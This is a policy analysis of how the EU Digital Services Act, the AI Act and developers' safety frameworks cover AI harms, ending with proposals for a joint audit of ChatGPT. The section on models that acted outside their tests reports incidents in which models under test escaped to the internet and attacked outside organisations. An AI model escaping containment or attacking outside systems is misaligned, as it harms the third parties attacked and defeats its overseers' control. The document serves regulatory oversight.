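Large-scale discrimination can fall inside or outside the DSA's scope depending on which system causes it. Suppose LinkedIn's recommender system showed engineering jobs mostly to men. LinkedIn would have to assess that risk, because it is a designated service and point (b) of the DSA names non-discrimination. If employers instead used a language model in-house to rank applicants, and it also preferred men, women would lose the same jobs, but the DSA would not require an assessment because no designated service is involved.

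The DSA misses the second case because of a gap in coverage. The three developers' capability frameworks miss it mainly because their risk categories don't include a threshold for unfair ranking.

The open clause is most likely to cover discrimination, since the EU's code mentions it and Hacker and colleagues conclude that it qualifies as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems will also cover hiring software once they apply. A developer that left discrimination out of its assessment would find it hard to claim it had no warning of the risk.

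False answers are harder to bring under the AI Act because models tend to give them less often as they improve. But the total number can still rise if people use the better models more. For example, Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now long out of date. At those rates, GPT-4 gives more false answers in total if people ask it more than 0.40/0.29 ≈ 1.38 times as many questions. If they ask it twice as many, the total rises by 45%.

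Besides electoral errors such as a wrong voting date, the DSA can cover false statements about a person, under point (b). For example, ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. Hacker and colleagues think such a case is a serious individual harm but not a systemic risk if it remains exceptional. They would call false answers a systemic risk when there are enough of them to damage people's trust in information generally, including evidence used in court.

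However, the DSA applies only when the model is part of a designated service. The AI Act's high-risk rules can require a company to control false answers in, say, medical software, but most uses of ordinary chatbots aren't on the high-risk list. A popular chatbot that is too small for designation could therefore give bad answers about medicines without either law clearly requiring anyone to assess the problem. The code does list a model's tendency to invent facts among the things developers must consider, which Hacker and colleagues think makes the gap stranger, since the Act's definition may exclude that risk.

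### Emotional dependence and self-harm

OpenAI's criteria exclude the gradual dependence of people who come to rely on a chatbot for company, as the third section explained. A chatbot's bad response to someone who is thinking about self-harm would also be hard to fit under these criteria. A death is irremediable, but the severity criterion requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

A rare harm can affect many people when a chatbot has many users. If a chatbot with 100 million users seriously worsens the condition of one user in 20,000, it harms 5,000 people. That would meet the harm threshold if the company added the cases together, but no single conversation comes close. California's definition of a catastrophic risk also misses these cases because it requires a single incident.

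The DSA has a suitable category in point (d), which covers serious harm to mental well-being. The Commission has shown that it will apply this category to a product's design as well as its content. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that endless new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

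The maximum fine would be 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if its 2025 revenue reached $186 billion, the most it reportedly hoped for. In November, the European Commission added a second preliminary finding, on the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

The argument against TikTok could also apply to a chatbot that flatters users or discourages them from ending a conversation. The evidence would be harder to interpret, because loneliness can cause heavy use as well as result from it. A randomised comparison could separate the two by giving some users a version that encourages breaks and contact with friends.

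Here too, the limit is which companies the rules cover. A companion app with two million users, many of them teenagers, might do more harm per person than TikTok, but it isn't a designated service. Its developer may not have trained the underlying model, in which case the AI Act's duties on the most advanced models would fall on another company. That company could consider the risk under the code's open clause, which mentions public mental health, but it may know little about how the app behaves.

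### What developers publish about social harms

A developer might say that its safety framework doesn't need to cover harms such as bias because its ordinary testing does. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They checked 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 183 sources of post-release evaluations, for coverage of subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices.

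The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously, but only the developer has reliable information about where its training data came from or what infrastructure it used. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers and found that such disclosures often had low priority unless they helped a product's adoption or a regulation required them.

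A company that published no result may still have run the test and kept the result private. Reporting may also have declined for reasons other than companies' attention to dangerous capabilities, such as growing secrecy among competitors. Still, outsiders can't rely on unpublished tests, and these findings weaken the claim that harms left out of a framework get proper attention elsewhere. The interviews also give a reason to prefer a named category to an open clause, because developers seem to disclose more when a rule specifies what to report.

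### Danger without an audience

The DSA has the opposite weakness. Its "public security" category is broad enough to include a biological attack or a large cyber attack, but its duties apply to providers of designated services. Those duties may not cover a dangerous model that has no public users, or one that users reach through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests directly to the model.

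| Danger | What the DSA covers | Rules better suited to it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uses a powerful model only inside the company | Nothing, as there is no service | Safety frameworks; the AI Act, if its research exemption doesn't apply |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and remove its safeguards | Only what they later spread on designated services | Security requirements in the AI Act and the frameworks |
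| A chatbot privately helps someone make a weapon | Possibly the wider pattern, if the chatbot belongs to a designated service | Biological and chemical thresholds; the EU code's weapons category |
| Criminals run AI agents through an API | The designated services on which the agents act, but not the agents' developer | Cyber thresholds; the EU code's cyber offence category |

Suppose a criminal rents access to a model and has its agents open 10,000 fake accounts on Instagram. Meta has to consider fake accounts in its DSA risk assessment, but the model's developer has no duty under the DSA. If the same agents attack a hospital's computers instead, the DSA doesn't cover the attack because no designated service is involved.

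In all four rows, the gap is in who the rules cover. Article 34 leaves open which risks a provider must assess, but adding risks to that list doesn't change who counts as a provider. Lowering the threshold from 45 million users to one million wouldn't help much either, because a model in internal use has no outside users to count, and stolen weights can be dangerous in the hands of one person.

This division of labour is sensible as long as the other rules work. A law about online services would become unmanageable if it also had to regulate laboratories. The AI Act is supposed to cover powerful models regardless of their audience, and several incidents in 2026 tested whether it does.

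### Models that acted outside their tests

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic reported a similar incident that summer, in which a Claude model under test had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each reported further cases in which models under test had acted on real outside systems. In the British case, the government institute had run the test, not the developer.

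These incidents fit the capability categories well. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that experts saw the Hugging Face breach as an example of the long-recognised risk of losing control over advanced AI. "Loss of control" and "cyber offence" are on the code's list of risks that developers must always assess.

OpenAI may also have had an early warning. According to a legal analysis reprinted in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. If so, the problem was more the company's response than its list of risks.

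OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, but Huxiu lists both companies among more than 30 providers that received requests in August. Both dates could be right if there were two rounds of requests.

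The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that one subject was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

Whether the Commission can go further depends partly on how the Act treats research, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised. The argument that the Act doesn't apply combines several definitions, which Huxiu sets out. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. A company that is only testing a model may not yet be its provider.

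As the first section noted, Andrš thinks the Act may still apply. The argument is probably stronger if employees already use the model every day to write the company's software, because it is then arguably no longer a prototype. It is also stronger if the company later releases the model, since the Commission could then ask how the company assessed it beforehand. It is weakest for a model that the company tests once and never uses again, although that model could do just as much damage if it escaped.

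Reporting rules can also miss incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future ones. A regulator that learns of only some escapes will struggle to tell whether developers are getting better at containing their models.

A research exemption makes sense because most experiments put nobody outside the laboratory at risk, and scientists shouldn't need a regulator's approval for every one. It makes much less sense for a model that can escape the laboratory on its own. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for ordinary research and end it when a developer tests a very capable model for skills such as hacking.

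Huxiu describes a partial version of this approach in Illinois, where a state law lists development among the activities that bring a company under its rules. The main disclosure duties still depend on deployment, but assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits indirectly cover earlier stages.

A general clause about risks wouldn't have solved the problem in the EU, because the code already named the right ones. The research exemption is a gap in coverage. If the Commission decides the Act does apply and then takes no action, the problem will be enforcement instead.

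### Risks that fit neither list well

Hacker and colleagues argue that both EU laws overlook risks arising from several AI systems together. They borrow the idea from finance, where a systemic risk is the danger that a whole system breaks down, not just one part. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks led to other failures across the financial system.

AI agents could produce something similar. Suppose a bank can pay out 10% of its deposits in a day, and many of its customers let AI agents from several developers manage their savings. A false rumour appears that the bank is in trouble. Each agent moves its customer's money within seconds, which is a sensible precaution if the other agents are about to do the same. Together they withdraw 30% of the deposits, and the bank fails even though it was sound.

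An assessor who tested each agent alone might find nothing wrong with it. A DSA auditor could examine how the rumour spread if it started on a designated service, but not how the agents reacted. The EU code lists collusion and poor coordination with other AI systems among the model tendencies developers should consider, which gives a conscientious developer a reason to test for such interactions. But one developer can't easily test its agents against those of all its competitors, and the code doesn't make anyone responsible for how the agents interact.

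Article 34 of the DSA never mentions the environment, and the companies' frameworks have no threshold for climate damage. Hacker and colleagues think both the DSA and the AI Act can still cover it. They point out that the most advanced models use disproportionately more energy and water, so climate damage meets the AI Act's "specific to" requirement more easily than false answers do. The code also lists environmental harm among its examples.

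The argument for covering climate harm under the DSA is that health and fundamental rights depend on a habitable planet. This reads the open clause very broadly. Almost anything a large company does affects the climate a little, so an auditor would have no obvious limit on what to examine. If lawmakers want audits to cover energy use, it would be better to name it in the law and say what companies should measure.

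When many organisations use the same model, they can also create a risk that audits of each organisation will miss. Suppose five employers use software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and 10,000 qualified people apply to all five. If each employer uses different software and the errors are independent, the chance of being rejected by all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so about three people are rejected everywhere. If all five use the same model and it gives each applicant the same result every time, 2,000 people are rejected everywhere.

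Each employer wrongly rejects 2,000 people in both situations, so an auditor who examined one employer at a time couldn't tell the two situations apart. The auditor would have to match applicants across all five companies. Neither the DSA's audit rules nor the code's provisions on outside evaluators give anyone access to the data needed to do this.

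## ChatGPT under both sets of rules, and proposals for a joint audit

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI develops the models behind it, follows its own safety framework and has signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI, so content-harm and capability-based risk categories now both apply to one product.

### The designation and the first audit

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three have until January 2027 to meet their new duties, although some press reports gave earlier dates.

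OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU over the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* notes that companies supply these numbers themselves and that the Commission publishes them without endorsing their methods. Counting errors hardly matter for ChatGPT, since OpenAI would have had to overcount about three and a half times for the true number to fall below 45 million. Roblox reported 46.6 million users, so an overcount of 4% would put its true number below that level.

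Under the European Commission's audit rules, OpenAI's first audited period starts around the start of 2027, and the auditor must complete the first report within a year. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish it, so the public may not see it until April 2028.

France is due to elect a president in spring 2027. An auditor checking what ChatGPT told French voters may not report until months later, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model that gave the answers. The auditor would need OpenAI to have kept the old model or a good sample of its answers.

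The designation brings duties besides the audit. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI will have to give approved outside researchers access to data and publish an archive of its advertisements. OpenAI had recently announced that it would show advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe. They also think OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of news publishers, because point (b) of Article 34 includes media pluralism.

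### Whether the DSA covers ordinary chat

ChatGPT sometimes searches the web before it answers and sometimes relies on what the model learned in training. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The longer European Commission press release calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition, but is unclear on whether the strictest duties also apply to answers that involve no search.

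Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election and then discusses whom to vote for. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on Politico's reporting, the list should fall under the DSA but the discussion may not. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine". She said risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and addictive design, fall outside the strongest obligations.

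The Commission could have classed ChatGPT as an online platform instead. But platform law protects companies from liability for material their users post, and The Next Web argues that this label would have implied a model's answers are other people's content.

The main argument for covering chat is that Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and any "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably such a system. They add that even if it isn't, an auditor could examine how OpenAI designs and trains the model, because this affects the search answers too. Recital 25 of the audit rules provides a little more support because it mentions chat functions, but it is about audit methods and doesn't settle which functions the law covers.

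The best precedent for the narrow reading is the Commission's designation of Snapchat, which covered its social network but not its messaging service. However, Snapchat's messages pass between users, while OpenAI's own system writes all of ChatGPT's answers, which weakens the comparison.

The narrow reading could also reward a bad design decision. Suppose a million people ask ChatGPT for a voting date. With invented error rates of 0.1% when it searches the web and 2% when it doesn't, the numbers of wrong answers would be:

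| | Wrong answers after a search | Wrong answers without a search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT searches for 80% of the questions | 800 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| ChatGPT searches for 40% of the questions | 400 | 12,000 | 12,400 |

If OpenAI halved the number of searches to save money, an auditor who looked only at search answers would see errors fall by half, even though total errors had more than doubled. An auditor might avoid this mistake even on a narrow reading of the rules, since the choice of when to search is arguably part of the search engine's design. But that argument doesn't cover conversations in which someone writes to ChatGPT about despair and has no reason to search.

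The broad reading seems better, because the same model produces both kinds of answer in the same conversation. But OpenAI writes the risk assessment, so it will choose between the readings first. If it leaves out chat, its auditor will have to decide whether the assessment is complete, and the large audit firms have so far avoided questions of legal interpretation. The Commission may have to decide instead.

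### Recital 118 and the division of supervision

Under recital 118 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 118*), models inside designated services are subject to the DSA's rules on managing risk, so the AI Act's "corresponding obligations" should be "presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption no longer holds if significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover "emerge and are identified" in the models.

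This makes sense for the wrong voting date, which OpenAI would have to assess under the DSA anyway. It is riskier for weapons. The DSA's point (c) covers "public security", so OpenAI could argue that its DSA assessment also meets its AI Act duty to assess biological risks. But a company can write a DSA assessment without testing how much its model helps a novice make a weapon.

OpenAI would have trouble winning that argument. The recital applies only "to the extent" that a model is embedded in a designated service, and OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API. A recital also can't override Article 55. By signing the code, OpenAI separately promised to assess the specified systemic risks, which include weapons.

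The words "emerge and are identified" are still a problem, because someone has to look for a risk before they can identify it, and a company that relies on the presumption has less reason to look. Hacker and colleagues think the presumption could work only if the DSA assessment included how AI and platforms make each other's risks worse.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes the AI Office the Act's sole enforcer for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for systems that are, or form part of, a designated service. ChatGPT falls into both categories. Under the DSA, the Commission supervises ChatGPT in cooperation with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

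The Omnibus describes the DSA's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits as the "first point of entry" for assessing such systems. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Hacker and colleagues read the Commission's original proposal as leaving all advance investigation of these hybrid systems to its DSA staff. The adopted text lets those staff ask for the AI Office's opinion on any risk assessment under the AI Act, so the two groups can at least compare their conclusions.

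The Commission's DSA staff and the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, can't freely share evidence. According to the European Parliament and Council, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose a DSA auditor's confidential files showed that ChatGPT gave detailed weapons advice in Hungarian. The DSA staff could act on the files, but the AI Office would need OpenAI's consent before using them to enforce the AI Act. The AI Office could still demand its own evidence and appoint its own outside auditors, so the restriction would mainly cause delay and repeated work.

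### What auditors would request from OpenAI

The table compares the evidence for three conversations with ChatGPT. The DSA column assumes that the law covers ordinary chat.

| Conversation | A DSA auditor would request | An assessor using OpenAI's framework and the EU code would request |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gives the wrong voting date | A random sample of answers about voting, by language, with and without a web search; how many people asked; how often ChatGPT sent them to the electoral authority; error rates before and after each fix | Nothing under OpenAI's framework; under the code, OpenAI's record of why it did or didn't treat false answers as a systemic risk |
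| ChatGPT privately helps someone make a biological weapon | OpenAI's assessment of risks to public security; how it enforces its usage rules; the number of blocked conversations and banned accounts | Tests of a model that hardly ever refuses; experts' views on how much the help adds for a novice; attempts to defeat the safeguards; records of who can copy the model's weights |
| A user in mental distress talks to ChatGPT every night | Long simulated conversations, including some with teenage users; how often ChatGPT suggests human help; data on very heavy use; internal decisions about features that keep people talking | Nothing under OpenAI's framework; under the code, its record of how it considered public mental health |

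On the narrow reading of the designation, a DSA auditor could request little about the distressed user. Under the capability rules, an assessor would get at most one internal record. The Next Web mentions a California lawsuit by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine as an example of the litigation over people who use chatbots for companionship, so the case is plausible.

Tests for this risk need long conversations. If ChatGPT responds badly to one distressed message in 1,000, a person who sends 200 such messages has about an 18% chance of receiving at least one bad reply (1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18). The real figure could be higher or lower, because earlier replies in a conversation affect later ones. Testers who try only single messages may still conclude that ChatGPT is safe.

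For the weapons conversation, the DSA auditor and the capability assessor would both want OpenAI's records of blocked conversations. The DSA auditor would use them to check whether OpenAI enforces its rules consistently. The assessor would use them to look for people who got past the safeguards, because one success by a capable person matters more than many blocked attempts by curious teenagers.

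### Three ways to set a joint scope

Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis". A company would reassess each DSA risk to account for the AI it has added to its service, and each AI Act risk to account for the service in which people use the model. It would also look for new risks created by combining the two. In their example, Microsoft would have to test the language model in its search engine Bing for safety, and also consider how AI answers change what people find and how the size of Bing's audience increases the effect of the model's errors.

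ChatGPT could pose a combined risk if people published false voting dates on web pages designed to appear in its search results. Testers who examined the model without web access wouldn't find this problem, and an auditor who checked only the list of sources might miss how confidently the model repeated the false date.

The analysis would also lead to broader countermeasures. Hacker and colleagues argue that a platform with a biased model must both filter the model's output and stop its recommender system from concentrating the biased output on vulnerable people, even if users then spend less time on the service. However, the proposal has no common scale or thresholds, so two companies could produce analyses that can't be compared.

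The same article sorts systemic risks into four levels by what the AI model is connected to. The table applies these levels to the example of a wrong voting date and adds who would hold the evidence.

| Level | Invented example | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Hundreds of products built on one OpenAI model give the same wrong date | OpenAI and the companies that made the products |
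| Several models | ChatGPT and its competitors give the same wrong date because they learned from similar data | All the developers |
| Model and platform | ChatGPT's search function finds a false date and shows it to millions of people | OpenAI |
| Model and institution | An electoral authority uses the model to answer voters' letters | OpenAI and the authority |

OpenAI holds all the evidence for only one of the four levels, so even an excellent joint audit of OpenAI would leave much of this framework unexamined. The levels are probably more useful to the Commission, which can request information from many companies.

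*Scenario-based scoping* starts from a possible chain of events instead of a category. A scenario describes who uses the system, which functions they use, what goes wrong and who suffers. The auditor then requests the evidence needed to assess the scenario, regardless of which law would usually cover that evidence. OpenAI already has to write scenarios for systemic risks under the EU code, so this approach would extend an existing practice.

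A 15-year-old might talk to ChatGPT every night for two months and begin to hint at self-harm. The auditor would want to know how ChatGPT normally responds, which is the usual DSA evidence, and also whether the model can recognise the hints when testers draw out its best performance. If ChatGPT responds badly even though the model can recognise the hints, OpenAI probably needs to change the product or its instructions. If the model can't recognise them, OpenAI needs a better model or a separate system to detect distress. The auditor would need both kinds of evidence to tell which remedy to try.

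Twenty harms, three functions (search, chat and agents) and 24 official languages give 20 × 3 × 24 = 1,440 possible scenarios, far more than anyone could test well. OpenAI would be tempted to choose the ones it had already prepared for, so it would be better for the auditor to choose them, with at least one scenario for every DSA category and every specified systemic risk. This would also reduce the danger of testing a vivid scenario instead of a less dramatic but more common harm.

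*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, have deep access to information, and provide continuing assurance that responds to changes in risk. Such an auditor could follow a problem from the people who test a model to the people who run ChatGPT.

The proposal also includes different levels of assurance, which would be particularly useful in a joint audit. A DSA audit requires reasonable assurance, which auditors can rarely give about what a model can't do. With graded levels, an auditor could report high confidence about OpenAI's record of referring voters to official sources and much lower confidence about the model's limits. Because the proposal focuses on leading AI companies, it would complement DSA audits of marketplaces and social networks.

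### The case for a joint scope and the objections

The argument for examining both kinds of risk together can be set out in four steps:

1. One product can cause harms from both sets of categories.
2. Some of those harms are hard to find unless somebody examines the model and the service together.
3. Auditors could become competent to do this.
4. The extra findings would justify the money and attention they require.

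The claim about one product is clearly true of ChatGPT, but not of every company under either regime. A clothing marketplace with no advanced model doesn't need an assessment of biological weapons risk, and a developer whose model has no public users doesn't need a DSA audit. A joint scope therefore makes sense only for companies with products in ChatGPT's position, such as those that build advanced models into designated search engines or social networks.

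The false web pages are a good example of a harm that separate audits could miss. Hacker and colleagues regard Grok's sexualised images on X as an almost perfect real case of a model and a platform creating a risk together. But Article 34 already covers algorithms and misuse, so a diligent DSA auditor could test ChatGPT with false pages. The evidence that a joint scope is necessary is limited, although the first DSA audits give little reason to expect many auditors to run such tests on their own.

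Competence is a serious objection, because an accounting firm that can check OpenAI's complaints system may know nothing about pathogens. The European Commission's audit rules already address much of this problem by allowing several organisations to share an audit, or the main auditor to hire specialists. Each must meet the independence conditions, but they can pool their expertise to meet the competence requirement.

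The independence conditions could also exclude some of the few experts who already understand OpenAI's models. The rules warn against auditors that have provided other services to the company, such as tests carried out for the company's own purposes. A specialist that had recently tested ChatGPT's safeguards for OpenAI might therefore be ineligible to audit them. The restriction is still sensible, because it protects against people checking their own work.

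A joint audit can cost more than two separate ones, even when the overlap is large, because testing the model and service together adds work. As an invented example, suppose a DSA audit and a capability assessment cost €2 million each, and €500,000 of the work in each is identical. Doing that work once reduces the total from €4 million to €3.5 million. If the combined tests then cost €800,000, the joint audit costs €4.3 million.

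The comparison also assumes that the company is already paying for both, but the code doesn't require a yearly audit. Adding the whole capability side to the DSA audit would therefore create a new legal duty. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company of OpenAI's size, but specialists' time might be.

The strongest objection seems to be that a joint audit would spread auditors' attention too thinly. DSA auditors already have a long list of requirements to check, and most have relied heavily on documents. If OpenAI's auditor also had to cover biological weapons and loss of control, it might check only that OpenAI had a testing policy. A clean conclusion on that basis could be worse than none, because readers might assume that somebody had tested the model.

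Combining the verdicts would also be a mistake. One negative conclusion already makes the overall DSA opinion negative, so readers of a combined verdict couldn't tell whether OpenAI had replied late to complaints or failed to secure a dangerous model.

These objections count against merging the two examinations completely. They are much weaker against a small joint test, in which a DSA auditor and a capability specialist agree on perhaps ten scenarios, run them together and publish separate conclusions. The rest of each examination could stay as it is, including the pre-release tests for weapons and cyber attack.

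The first audit of ChatGPT could include such a part without any change to the DSA, as long as OpenAI's auditor hired the specialists and treated the scenarios as tests of the service. The AI Office would still need OpenAI's consent to use the confidential results for enforcement. OpenAI could give that consent before anyone knows the results.
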